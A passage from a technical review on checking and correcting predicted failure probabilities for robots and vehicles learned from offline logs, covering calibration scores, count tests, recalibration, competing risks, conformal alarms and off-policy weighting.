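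Xue and colleagues therefore use one-step rollouts and rely on the cost function's wide margin so that these rollouts can reach violations. They also prove a weaker result, without any assumption about model error, that PROCO does not underestimate danger compared with the original method. This rules out one way PROCO could make a policy less safe, but the three worse results show that a policy can still become less safe in practice.

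An engineer can check the ensemble on held-out steps by counting how often the true next state falls within its predictions. But this check covers only recorded situations, and a log without failures has no examples of a robot losing its balance.

### Near misses and distance to the constraint

One substitute label is PROCO's cost function, which marks steps that come close to a violation. Near misses are more common than failures, so a predictor has more examples to learn from. It is unclear whether near misses occur in the same states and for the same reasons as failures.

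The best evidence from PROCO is that it almost never rated a state as safe when a version of FISOR with access to many real violations rated that state as infeasible. However, the constraints in these tasks are limits on distance, contact or speed, so a step close to the limit is by definition close to a violation. There are no such steps before a sudden failure like the snapped motor cable.

Other experiments with near misses don't answer the question either. RCI's highway test counts close approaches as violations, so its results don't show how many crashes the method prevented. Tennenholtz and colleagues made narrow escapes from enemy bullets a hidden cost in one of their Atari-style games. They did this to imitate human dislike and did not measure whether the escapes predicted hits.

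Distance alone can also be misleading. The cart from the earlier example cannot stop in time if it is 0.8 metres from the wall and moving at 2 metres per second, but at 0.5 metres per second it needs only 6 centimetres to stop. The function that PROCO accepted for the 0.3-metre hazard task uses distance without speed, so it would give the same result in both cases. Subtracting the braking distance from the distance to the wall gives a better label, and a log that records position and speed is enough to compute it.

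To turn near misses into a failure rate, an engineer has to multiply their frequency by the probability that a near miss becomes a failure. If the log has no failures, that probability is unknown, and near misses do not even lower the upper bound on the failure rate. Suppose a robot completed 1,000 walks without falling and had one near miss in each of 200 of them. With no falls in 200 near misses, the upper bound on the risk per near miss is about 1.5 per cent. Multiplying this by the 20 per cent of walks with a near miss gives an upper bound of 0.3 per cent per walk, the same as the bound from the 1,000 walks alone.

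A second record can supply the missing risk of a fall per near miss. If an older log of the same robot contains 2,000 near misses and 10 of them ended in falls, that risk is about 0.5 per cent, and the estimate for the new log is 0.1 per cent per walk. This assumes that a near miss is equally dangerous in both logs, which may not hold if the policies differ. For example, a policy that passes closer to obstacles but reacts faster could have more near misses and fewer collisions.

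## How can predicted failure probabilities be checked and corrected?

Engineers need to compare a failure predictor's probabilities with failures that were not in its training data, whatever labels it learned from. Several common scores are little help when failures are rare, because a predictor that never predicts a failure scores close to the best possible.

### Scores that hide missing failures

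Suppose the test data contain 10,000 steps and 10 failures, with eight failures in 100 stumbles and two in 9,900 ordinary strides. The table compares four predictors. "Correct risks" outputs the observed failure rate in each group, 8 per cent for a stumble and 0.02 per cent for a stride, and "quarter risks" outputs a quarter of those values.

| Measure | Always zero | Base rate | Correct risks | Quarter risks |
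|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Brier score | 0.001000 | 0.000999 | 0.000936 | 0.000972 |
| Log loss | infinite | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.0053 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0.00075 |
| Observed failures divided by predicted | infinite | 1 | 1 | 4 |
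| Calibration intercept | infinite | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Calibration slope | undefined | undefined | 1 | 1 |

Accuracy is the share of steps classified correctly using a cut-off, which is 0.5 here. None of the four predictors gives a failure probability above 0.5, so they all classify the 9,990 safe steps correctly and miss the 10 failures.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures how well a model ranks failures above non-failures. The precision-recall curve shows, for every cut-off, what share of alarms are real (precision) and what share of failures raise an alarm (recall). Dividing every prediction by four doesn't change the area under either curve. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out that both areas would stay the same even if a cancer model's probabilities were divided by 100, but doctors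 following the model would then advise against advanced surgery even for women at extremely high risk. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed that the precision-recall area is not generally better than AUC for comparing models, although some researchers prefer it when events are rare.

The Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities, responds to their level, but only slightly when failures are rare. In a state with true hazard q, a prediction p has an expected score of

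$$q(1-q)+(p-q)^2.$$

If a failure has true probability q and a model predicts p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², where lower is better. The first term is the same for every model and usually far larger than the second. Predicting 0 makes the second term q², so it scores better than any estimate above 2q. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2026) gives the example of an event with a true risk of 10 per cent. Predicting 0 gives an expected score of 0.1 and predicting 25 per cent gives a worse one, 0.1125, though most safety engineers would prefer the overestimate.

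A model can also have a low Brier score when its probabilities are badly wrong. Among the models Andersen and colleagues trained to predict low blood sugar, the random forest without rebalancing had the lowest Brier score, but its calibration slope was 0.11, so its log-odds were about nine times too spread out.

As in training, log loss (the average cross-entropy) is clearly worse for "always zero" than for the base rate. Even if a program replaces 0 with one in a million, the loss is 0.0138, compared with 0.0079 for the base rate. But log loss also improves with better ranking, so the predictor with quarter risks beats the base rate even though its probabilities add up to only 2.5 failures when 10 occurred.

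Giving failures more weight in the score favours predicted probabilities that are too high, as it does in training. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) weights each loan default by roughly the inverse of the default rate, so that the common outcome does not dominate the log loss. With these weights, the constant prediction that scores best is about one half instead of the base rate.

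Scoring failures and safe cases separately is also hard to interpret. According to *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026), Wallace and Dahabreh proposed splitting the Brier score this way because they found that models underestimate rare-class probabilities even when overall calibration looks good. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) found that clinical models had much higher Brier scores on positive cases than on negative ones. But correct probabilities also produce such a gap. In the example, the predictor with correct risks scores 0.88 on the failures and 0.00006 on the safe steps, because even a correct risk is usually far below 1.

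Expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed failure frequency across groups of predictions, weighted by group size. If a model predicts too few failures in every group, this error cannot exceed the base rate, so an error of 0.001 may look excellent even though the model missed every failure. Using ten groups of equal width also puts all hazards below 0.1 in one group, which covers nearly every step in a robot's log.

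The most direct signs that a model predicts too few failures are a ratio of observed to predicted failures above 1 and a calibration intercept above 0. The calibration slope measures the spread of the predictions, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. Van Calster and colleagues tested an ovarian cancer model on 894 women. Its AUC was 0.91, but 23 per cent more women had malignant tumours than it predicted. Recalibrating the model improved its Brier score and log loss but worsened its accuracy and F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

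Predicting the base rate for every case gives the correct total number of failures but doesn't separate dangerous cases from safe ones, so engineers also need to measure how well the predictions rank cases by risk. If there are enough failures, they should also compute the ratio between predicted and observed failures separately for each recognisable kind of danger.

### A test that needs only a few failures

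Calibration curves and slopes require many failures. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) cites rules of thumb of 100 events (here, failures) for a calibration slope or AUC and 200 for a curve, but warns that precision also depends on how the predictions are distributed. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) recommends at least 100 events and ideally 200.

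Riley and colleagues show how inaccurate calibration curves can be when they are estimated from small test sets. They simulated 100 tests of a COVID-19 model whose predicted risks were exactly right, each with 100 patients and about 43 events. For patients with a predicted risk below 5 per cent, the true risk estimated from the curves ranged from about 0 to 30 per cent.

The walking robot's whole log has only 50 falls. Suppose engineers hold out a random fifth of the walks, 205 in all, and find 10 falls among them. Adding up the predicted hazards over every step of these walks gives the expected number of falls, E. If the walks are independent and each is unlikely to end in a fall, the number of falls N approximately follows a Poisson distribution. If the model predicts E = 4, the probability of at least 10 falls is

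$$P(N\ge 10)=1-e^{-4}\sum_{k=0}^{9}\frac{4^k}{k!}\approx 0.008.$$

A model with correct probabilities would produce an excess this large less than once in 100 tests, so the underprediction is very likely real, even with only 10 falls. Walks that stop at a time limit cause no problem, because each contributes predicted hazards only up to its last recorded step.

The next table shows how many failures it takes to reject a model at the 5 per cent level, and how often the test would reject a model that predicts half the true number of failures.

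| Failures predicted | Failures needed to reject the model | Chance of detecting a model that predicts half the true number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 14% |
| 2 | 6 | 21% |
| 4 | 9 | 41% |
| 10 | 16 | 84% |
| 20 | 29 | 97% |

Passing the test is weak evidence when the model predicts few falls. With four predicted falls, a model that misses half of all falls would pass 59 per cent of the time.

The test is also invalid if the falls share a cause. If five of the 10 happened on the same loose tile, the data contain only six separate events, and six or more would occur 21 per cent of the time if the model's prediction of four were correct. The test is also invalid if engineers deliberately put exactly 10 falls in the held-out data, because the count is then not random. It is uninformative on the training data for most models, because fitting already makes the predicted and actual totals match.

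### Whole episodes and longer horizons

Engineers should hold out whole episodes for testing. Suppose a car stays over a lane marking for 40 steps and engineers instead hold out a random fifth of all steps. About 32 of the violating steps end up in the training data and eight in the test data, so the test measures how well the model has memorized one event. If several episodes share a floor, a day or a faulty part, engineers should hold them out together.

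Episodes that engineers used to choose a model are not a fair test of it. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) finalizes each controller, then runs new, independent landings and records each one as safe or unsafe. Engineers who have only a log cannot run new landings, but they can set aside some episodes and leave them untouched until the model is final.

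Predicted hazards can add up to the correct number of failures and still give wrong probabilities over longer periods. In the earlier example, half of all episodes carry no risk and the other half have a hazard of 0.002 per step. A model whose inputs don't distinguish the two groups or include elapsed time would learn the average over all recorded steps, about 0.0006. It would pass the count test but predict that 5.9 per cent of episodes fail within 100 steps, when 9.1 per cent do. Over 1,000 steps it would predict 45 per cent, close to the true 43 per cent.

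Tests over longer horizons also check the hazard predictor on predicted states, which one-step tests do not. Engineers can start rollouts from the first state of each held-out episode, let a copy of the logging policy choose the actions, and compare the predicted and observed shares of failures within 10, 100 and 1,000 steps. They should use only one or a few starting points per episode, because a single fall at step 500 lies within 100 steps of 100 different starting points, and counting it 100 times would make the evidence look far stronger than it is.

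### Correcting the probabilities

If the predicted total is wrong, the simplest correction adds the same number *a* to every log-odds, as the correction for resampling does. *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* finds *a* by fitting a logistic regression in which the old log-odds have a fixed weight of 1. For small hazards, *a* is close to ln(N/E), where N is the observed number of failures and E is the predicted number. With 10 observed falls and four predicted ones, *a* is about 0.92, which multiplies each hazard by about 2.5. But 10 falls are compatible with a true expected number between 4.8 and 18.4, so the right multiplier could be between 1.2 and 4.6. If the training data were resampled, it's better to undo that shift first with the odds correction, because this doesn't use up any held-out failures.

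Platt scaling also adjusts the slope, turning a prediction p into a corrected probability q:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=a+b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

*Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* notes that shifting the intercept is usually not enough for a model fitted on a small sample, because the model is probably overfitted. A predictor trained on 40 falls is therefore likely to need a slope correction too, but 10 held-out falls are too few to estimate one accurately. A small error in b greatly distorts the predicted probabilities of rare events. With a = 0 and b = 0.8, a hazard of 10 per cent rises to 15 per cent, while a hazard of one in a million rises to 16 in a million. Changing a can correct the total number of predicted falls, but too large a share of them would still be assigned to ordinary strides.

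Isotonic regression assumes only that the corrected probability never decreases as the predicted risk rises. It sorts the steps by predicted risk and merges neighbouring groups until the observed failure frequency never falls from one group to the next. With few failures, the corrected probabilities are often extreme. Every step ranked below the lowest-ranked failure gets a probability of exactly 0, and if the highest-ranked step is a failure, it gets a probability of 1. A corrected hazard of 0 on ordinary strides could remove thousands of small risks from a rollout.

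| Method | What it can correct | Rough number of held-out failures |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept shift | The overall level | 25 for a standard error of about 20% |
| Platt scaling | The level and the spread | 100 |
| Isotonic regression | Any error that preserves the ranking | 200 or more |

The last two numbers come from rules of thumb for checking a slope and a curve, so they only roughly indicate how many failures a correction needs. None of the three methods helps a model that ranks states badly. An intercept shift automatically makes the predicted and observed totals match on the data used for the correction, so testing the result requires further held-out episodes.

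### Censored episodes and several kinds of ending

Checks over longer horizons have to account for censored recordings, which stop before the outcome is known. Chen (2024), in *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes*, warns against discarding them, because the cases without an event may have features that make the event less likely. Suppose that by step 500, four of 100 robots have fallen and 20 have reached their goal. Forty recordings then stop for unrelated reasons, and two of the remaining 36 robots fall later. Dividing the six falls by all 100 robots gives a failure rate of 6 per cent, while leaving out the 40 censored recordings gives 10 per cent.

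The Aalen–Johansen estimator, a standard method for data with several kinds of ending, gives a figure between the two:

$$0.04+0.76\times\frac{2}{36}\approx 0.082.$$

The 0.76 is the share of robots that were still walking at step 500. In general, the estimated probability that ending k has occurred by step n is

$$\hat F_k(n)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\hat S_{t-1}\,\frac{d_{k,t}}{m_t},$$

where d is the number of endings of type k at step t, m is the number of episodes still under observation, and Ŝ is the estimated probability that no ending has occurred before step t.

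Falls and arrivals at the goal are competing risks, because whichever comes first rules out the other. If the hazard per step is 0.001 for a fall and 0.004 for an arrival, about 20 per cent of robots fall within 1,000 steps. Treating arrivals as censored would give 63 per cent, the share that would fall if no robot reached the goal.

Alberge, Haugomat and colleagues (2026), in *On the calibration of survival models with competing risks*, propose two measures for this setting. One compares the true share of episodes that have had ending k by time τ with the model's average prediction:

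$$\text{cal}_k(\tau)=\big|F_k(\tau)-\mathbb{E}_x[\hat F_k(\tau\mid x)]\big|.$$

In practice, the Aalen–Johansen estimate replaces the true share. The measure combines these gaps over time and sums the results across all endings.

Their other measure, CR D-calibration, checks the timing. For each episode that ended in a fall, it takes the predicted probability of a fall by that time and divides it by the predicted probability of ever falling. If the predictions are right and nothing is censored, these ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The measure splits each censored episode among the possible endings according to the model's predictions. It also assumes that every episode would eventually have one of the listed endings and that the predictions extend far enough to cover it. These assumptions fit the walking robot poorly, because it is usually still on its feet at step 1,000. Comparing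 average predictions with the Aalen–Johansen estimate avoids these assumptions but needs enough data to make the estimate accurate.

Alberge and colleagues trained several models on the records of 10,000 breast-cancer patients, who could die of the cancer, of heart disease or of another cause. Two neural networks, DeepHit and SurvTRACE, failed the statistical tests for both measures in all five runs. The Aalen–Johansen estimator passed every time, although it gives all patients the same prediction. Across the datasets, most models other than DeepHit had their largest CR D-calibration error on the rarest ending. Part of that error may be noise, because the rarest ending has the fewest events to check against.

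They also correct the predictions by subtracting, at each time, the gap between the average prediction and the Aalen–Johansen estimate. This preserves the ranking of patients at that time. For rare failures, however, subtraction can produce negative probabilities. If the average is 2 percentage points too high, a prediction of 1 per cent becomes −1 per cent. Their alternative rescales the log-odds with one factor per time point, which keeps the probabilities valid. Subtraction gave better calibration throughout their experiments, while rescaling seemed more effective on larger datasets.

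Like the survival methods discussed earlier, these checks become unreliable when operators stop the most dangerous walks, and the Aalen–Johansen estimate is then also too low.

### How conformal methods limit missed failures

An alarm does not need calibrated probabilities, only a threshold that rarely misses a failure. Conformal prediction sets such thresholds by ranking past cases. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, apply it to warnings for drivers and for a robot that grasps objects. To miss at most a share ε of failures, the simplest version works as follows:

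1. Collect T held-out failures and record the predicted risk of each at the time when a warning would have been useful.
2. Choose a whole number k so that k/(T + 1) is at most ε.
3. Issue a warning whenever the predicted risk is at least as high as the k-th lowest of the T recorded values.

The method assumes that the new failure and the T old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. The new failure is then equally likely to take any of the T + 1 ranks, so it falls below the threshold with probability k/(T + 1). With 19 old failures and k = 1, the system misses 5 per cent of new failures on average. With the robot's 10 held-out falls, the limit on the average miss rate would be about 9 per cent. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model gives more false alarms.

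The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of recorded failures and new failures, so a particular system may still miss more than 5 per cent of failures. With 19 independent recorded failures and the lowest threshold, the probability that the system misses more than 5 per cent is 0.95¹⁹, or 38 per cent, and the probability that it misses more than 10 per cent is 14 per cent. We would need 59 recorded failures to be 95 per cent confident that the system misses at most 5 per cent.

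Missed warnings may also come in clusters. Luo and colleagues argue that this matters little to a single driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but could matter to a company with a large fleet. In two real driving datasets, they found little correlation between missed warnings.

The guarantee does not limit the number of false alarms or give the probability of a failure. Luo and colleagues report false-alarm rates below 1 per cent in many set-ups, but if a robot checked for danger at every step, a rate of 1 per cent would mean about 10,000 false alarms per million steps. A conformal threshold cannot replace the hazard in a rollout, because it limits the share of failures that occur without a warning but does not estimate how many failures will occur.

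### Better validation loss, worse control

Engineers often keep the version of a world model with the lowest validation loss, its average error on held-out data. Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection in RSSM World Models*, tested whether this method selects a good model. They trained world models on 872 human-piloted episodes of LunarLander, a simulated landing task, and used them with a planner that chose actions by simulating sequences 25 steps ahead.

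In one training run, the average score peaked at +153 after about 310 passes through the data and collapsed after pass 380, while validation loss kept improving. Of eight runs that differed only in their random seed, five collapsed. With one seed, the score fell from +99 to −32 on one graphics card but ended at +158 on another. In a direct comparison of several runs, the one with the worst late validation loss had the best final score, +189.

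Smolyanskiy and Shock screened 108 summaries of offline measurements, including the reward error over 25-step rollouts. None predicted collapse better than chance, and the most promising one failed on 12 new runs. In earlier versions of their paper, they claimed that a measure computed from the log could identify good models, but they withdrew this claim after testing more runs.

The world models also failed to predict crashes. A crash has a reward of −100. The reward predictor output about −80 when the model received the observation of the crash, but only −7 to −10 when the model had to predict the crash 25 steps ahead. A test on recorded states would therefore miss most of the error. Uncertainty about the exact step of the crash could explain part of the gap. A shortage of crashes in the data is a less likely explanation, since more than a fifth of the validation sequences came from episodes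 that scored −100 or lower. The crash error was similar in every run, so it does not explain why only some runs collapsed.

Other world-model experiments also found that models with lower error sometimes succeeded less often. In *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026), the version with the lowest validation loss succeeded in 90 per cent of trials of a pushing task, while the version from one training pass earlier succeeded in 98 per cent. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026), removing a training term that keeps a model's internal codes varied made the codes almost trivially easy to predict. The prediction error fell more than ten-thousandfold, but success on one task dropped from 92 to 2 per cent. Most of these comparisons used a single set of 50 episodes, though a drop that large is unlikely to be chance.

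These studies measured control performance rather than the calibration of failure probabilities, but they show why a low average loss on held-out data is a poor substitute for checking failures over long horizons. Smolyanskiy and Shock suggest that their offline measures did not reveal the collapse because they covered logged states and short rollouts from those states, while the collapse developed over hundreds of steps under the planner's own actions.

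## Do the probabilities still hold for a policy that did not produce the log?

A predictor can pass every check in the previous section and still give wrong probabilities for a target policy, because those checks use failures that occurred under the logging policy. The target policy may reach different states and choose different actions.

### Slow and fast driving

Suppose the log of a delivery vehicle contains 5,000 slow trips and 1,000 fast ones. Ten of the slow trips (0.2 per cent) and 50 of the fast ones (5 per cent) ended in a collision. A predictor that ignores speed gives every trip a 1 per cent chance of a collision. It is calibrated on this log, because it predicts 60 collisions and 60 occurred.

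If a policy drives fast on a share f of its trips, its true collision rate is 0.2 + 4.8f per cent. The logging policy drove fast on one trip in six, so its rate was 1 per cent. A target policy that drives fast on half its trips has a rate of 2.6 per cent, but the predictor still gives 1 per cent.

Testing on held-out trips from the same log would not reveal the error, and shifting the intercept would not correct it, because the predicted total is already right. Checking slow and fast trips separately would reveal it, but engineers would have to know that speed matters. In a walking robot, the dangerous condition may be a combination of a dozen joint readings that nobody has thought to examine.

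### Different states and different actions

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, split the change between two policies into two factors. The target policy produces a state s and action a more or less often than the logging policy by the ratio

$$w(s,a)=\frac{d_{\text{target}}(s)}{d_{\text{log}}(s)}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{target}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{log}}(a\mid s)},$$

where d(s) is the share of time a policy spends in state s and π(a|s) is the probability that it chooses action a there. If both policies start from the same state, only the second factor matters for the first action. The first factor matters later, because a vehicle that accelerates on the straight enters the next corner at a higher speed.

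The effect has been measured on 192 recorded movements of a real robot arm. For each movement, a released world model predicted the next camera image in compressed form, with a margin around the prediction meant to contain the true outcome 90 per cent of the time. When the margin was set on mostly small movements and tested on mostly large ones, it contained the true outcome only 55 per cent of the time, although the world model had not changed. The two sets were deliberately made to differ in movement size, which was strongly correlated with the model's error, so a typical change of policy might lower the percentage less.

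A log also tends to show only one action in each situation. Xu and colleagues note that a model can fit such data without learning how another action would have changed the outcome. They fine-tuned a robot world model on demonstrations whose actions they had altered, and the chance that it scored a random success above a random failure rose from 0.50 to 0.74 on one set of tasks. With equal numbers of failures, the model also separated successes from failures better after training on the altered demonstrations than after training on new failures of the robot's own policy. But this method requires new trials to find out which altered actions fail.

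World models have similar trouble when the scene changes. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same robot policies in seven video world models and in a conventional simulator. It selected 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes for which a policy's success rate in the simulator differed by at least 30 percentage points. The world models understated the change in 95 per cent of comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate in the simulator from 100 per cent to 0. Two world models predicted a drop of 20 points, one predicted no change and four predicted an improvement. Selecting pairs with large changes makes understatement more likely than overstatement, but chance does not explain the result, because a second simulator run reproduced the changes to within about 2 points on average.

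The errors can also make the worst policies look better than they are. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared predicted and true success rates for four policies on three two-armed tasks, each in an easy and a hard version. On the line fitted to the baseline model's predictions, a policy that always fails has a predicted success rate of about 9 per cent, because the model often showed failed grasps as completed. *CaliBench* (2026) found that video world models put too much probability on too few outcomes. Some models that were almost perfectly calibrated for two equally likely outcomes did much worse when the probabilities were very unequal, as they are for a rare failure.

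### Predictions on imagined states

Rollouts cause a separate problem, even for the logging policy. Predictors trained on recorded states receive generated states, some of which could never occur in reality, as in the simulator that Singh audited.

*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) gives an example from a simple video game. A ship shoots at three targets, and a hit in the centre of one earns 20 points. The shape of the explosion shows the points earned. A world model that predicts each pixel from a small patch around it may miss the bullet below the target and draw a malformed explosion. No real screen looks like this, so recorded data cannot determine how many points it should earn. Even a hand-written reward function that is exact on every real screen fails here, because it awards points only for a proper explosion. A hard-coded rule for falls or collisions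 could fail in the same way.

Talvitie's remedy is to run the world model and the real environment side by side with the same actions. The reward predictor then learns to map each imagined state to the reward that the real environment gave at that step. With costs in place of rewards, his result bounds the average error in a policy's estimated total cost by

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big|\,c(s_t,a_t)-\hat c(z_t,a_t)\,\big|,$$

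where s_t is the real state and z_t the imagined one. The imagined state does not have to look right, as long as the predicted cost is right. In the game, this training made planning with the flawed model about as good as planning with a perfect one, while the exact reward function failed.

The proof assumes that the environment has no randomness and that the actions do not depend on the current state. Engineers can imitate the method with a log by replaying recorded actions inside the world model and pairing each imagined state with the recorded cost. But in a random environment, the imagined robot may be walking steadily at the step where the real one fell, and the predictor would learn to associate a steady gait with falling. Short replays reduce this mismatch, but they still contain only the 50 recorded falls and the logging policy's actions.

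### When does the problem disappear?

The probabilities still hold under the target policy if the predictor gives the correct failure probability for every state and action that policy reaches. For example, if 0.2 per cent of slow trips and 5 per cent of fast trips fail, a predictor that gives those probabilities is correct for any mix of slow and fast trips. When a world model generates the rollouts, they must also reach each state as often as the target policy would in reality, and the predictor must be correct on the simulated versions of those states.

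The recorded state must also include everything that affects both the risk and the logging policy's choices. Suppose the drivers in the log went fast only on dry roads, and the log does not record the weather. The 5 per cent rate is then the risk of driving fast on a dry road and may be far too low for a policy that also drives fast in the rain.

When failures are rare, it is hard to tell whether a predictor is correct. If the log had only 20 fast trips instead of 1,000, there would be a 36 per cent chance that none of them ended in a collision. The true rate could then be anywhere up to about 14 per cent, so engineers could not use the log to tell whether a predictor that gives 0.2 per cent is more accurate than one that gives 5 per cent. Checking a predictor with new trials can also take a lot of data. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*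 (2026) reports a failure rate of about 0.00036 for a four-legged robot. At that rate, engineers would need about 2,800 rollouts to expect one failure and 280,000 to expect 100.

### Weighting the logged failures

Importance weighting checks a prediction for the target policy with failures from the log. Each logged episode counts in proportion to how much more likely the target policy was to produce it:

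$$\hat F=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,y_i,\qquad w_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi_{\text{target}}(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{log}}(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})},$$

where y_i is 1 if episode i ended in a failure. In the driving example, the target policy drives fast three times as often as the logging policy, so a fast trip has a weight of 3. A slow trip has a weight of 0.6. The estimate is

$$\frac{50\times 3+10\times 0.6}{6000}=2.6\text{ per cent}.$$

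Applying the same weights to the predictions gives 1 per cent, so they are too low for this policy by a factor of 2.6.

Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) recommends calculating the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

and warns that a small value makes it difficult to know how good the new policy is. For rare failures, it is more informative to apply the formula to the failures alone. The 60 collisions are worth about 54 equally weighted ones, so little is lost here.

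### Ten failures that count as one

The loss is much greater when a policy makes many decisions per episode, because the ratios multiply. Suppose each trip has ten stretches of road, and the driver chooses a speed for each one separately. The logging policy goes fast on a stretch with probability 1/6 and the target policy with probability 1/2, so a trip with k fast stretches has weight 3^k × 0.6^(10−k). The table shows a log of 6,000 such trips with ten collisions.

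| Fast stretches in the trip | Collisions | Weight of each | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.76 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 2 | 3.8 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 1 | 18.9 | 3.8% |
| 7 | 1 | 472 | 94.2% |

The estimated collision rate is 8.4 per cent, but without the last trip it would be 0.5 per cent. The weights are so uneven that the ten collisions provide only as much information as 1.1 equally weighted ones. Even small differences between two policies can make the weights this uneven over 1,000 steps.

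Engineers often cap large weights, but this biases the result. A cap of 20 would lower the estimate in the example from 8.4 to 0.8 per cent. In the robot-arm experiment, weighting raised the share of outcomes inside the margin from 55 to 91 per cent but reduced the effective sample size from 500 to 73. When Mittal and Gupta capped the weights at 5, the effective sample size rose to 125, but the share fell to 84 per cent. Capping the ratio at each step does not solve the problem either. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) points out that such a cap does not limit the product over a whole trajectory.

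Another approach weights single steps by the ratio w(s, a) from earlier, which avoids the long product. *Sparsity-based Safety Conservatism for Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cho and Sun, 2024) describes a family of methods that estimate this ratio from the log. Mittal and Gupta instead train a classifier to distinguish the logging policy's states and actions from the target policy's, and convert its output into the ratio. The classifier can be trained without outcomes, but it needs examples of the states and actions the target policy reaches. A log has no such examples beyond the first step, so engineers would have to take them from rollouts, which are subject to the world model's errors.

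Weighting cannot make up for actions that never appear in the log. If every logged trip were slow, each would have a weight of 0.5 for the policy that drives fast half the time. The estimated collision rate would then be 0.1 per cent, which is lower than the rate for slow driving alone. You can detect the problem from the average weight, which is 0.5 here but should be close to 1.

### How cautious methods raise the estimate

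Many methods for learning safe policies deliberately overestimate cost where data are scarce. They often find those places by training several predictors on the same log and checking where they disagree. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the highest cost prediction from such an ensemble and describes this as a heuristic. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) uses the average prediction plus k standard deviations, where the engineer chooses k.

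*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) starts from a stronger guarantee. If a set of models is well calibrated, the highest cost under any model in the set is an upper bound on the true cost, with a stated probability. PROCO's proof needed a similar assumption about its ensemble. Finding the model with the highest cost is intractable, so the method adds a penalty to the cost instead.

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) presents LAMBDA, which draws five world models from an approximate probability distribution over the model's weights, simulates the policy in each, and uses the highest of the five cost estimates. In tests with a cost limit of 25 per episode, the average cost was between 9 and 23 on all six tasks. A version that averaged the five models was less safe, but it also dropped LAMBDA's optimistic reward estimates,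 so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the cautious cost estimates. LAMBDA also gives unsafe steps extra weight when it trains the cost predictor, which inflates the predicted probabilities before it selects the highest estimate.

Cho and Sun raise the logged costs themselves. If the log contains a state and action n times, they multiply the cost by

$$1+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n},$$

where α sets the strength of the penalty. For continuous states, they group similar states and apply a larger multiplier to groups whose members are far apart. This has a serious weakness when failures are rare, because multiplying a cost of 0 leaves it at 0. Twenty fast trips without a collision would still have no cost, however large the penalty.

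Li and colleagues lower the reward by λ times the variance among five predictions of the next state, and leave the failure estimate unchanged. With λ at 0.5 or below, their simulated policies earned high rewards in the world model but collided or failed to walk when tested on the real dynamics. With λ at 2 or above, the robots stood still or barely moved. A value of 1 worked well, but they could tell this only by testing the finished policies.

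| Method | Where the caution comes from | Tested on | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| As and colleagues | Highest cost among five world models | Six simulated navigation tasks, with new data gathered during training | Reward and cost per episode |
| Cho and Sun | Higher costs where data are sparse | Random decision problems with 50 states, and a simulated cart balancing a pole | Reward, and cost compared with a limit |
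| Li and colleagues | Lower reward where five predictions disagree | Three simulated robots and two real ones | Reward, and whether disagreement rose with prediction error |

None of these tests compared predicted violation probabilities with observed frequencies. Cho and Sun compared estimated and true costs before adding their penalty, and found the largest errors where the log had few visits. Li and colleagues found that disagreement closely followed the error in predicted movements as rollouts grew longer. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning sign, but it does not give the probability of a fall.

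### Why a cautious bound is not a probability

Disagreement among predictors reveals only the errors they do not share. Suppose engineers train five predictors on separate logs of 6,000 trips each, and all five ignore speed. Their estimates would scatter around 1 per cent with a standard error of about 0.13 percentage points, and the highest would average about 1.15 per cent. That is less than half the target policy's true rate of 2.6 per cent, and almost six times the true rate for a policy that always drives slowly. Predictors trained on one shared log would probably agree even more closely.

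Cautious predictions at each step also add up over an episode. If taking the highest prediction makes the walking robot's hazard four times too high on average, the estimated chance of a fall in 1,000 steps rises from 4.9 to 18 per cent. This can be higher than any single ensemble member's estimate, because a different member may supply the highest prediction at each step.

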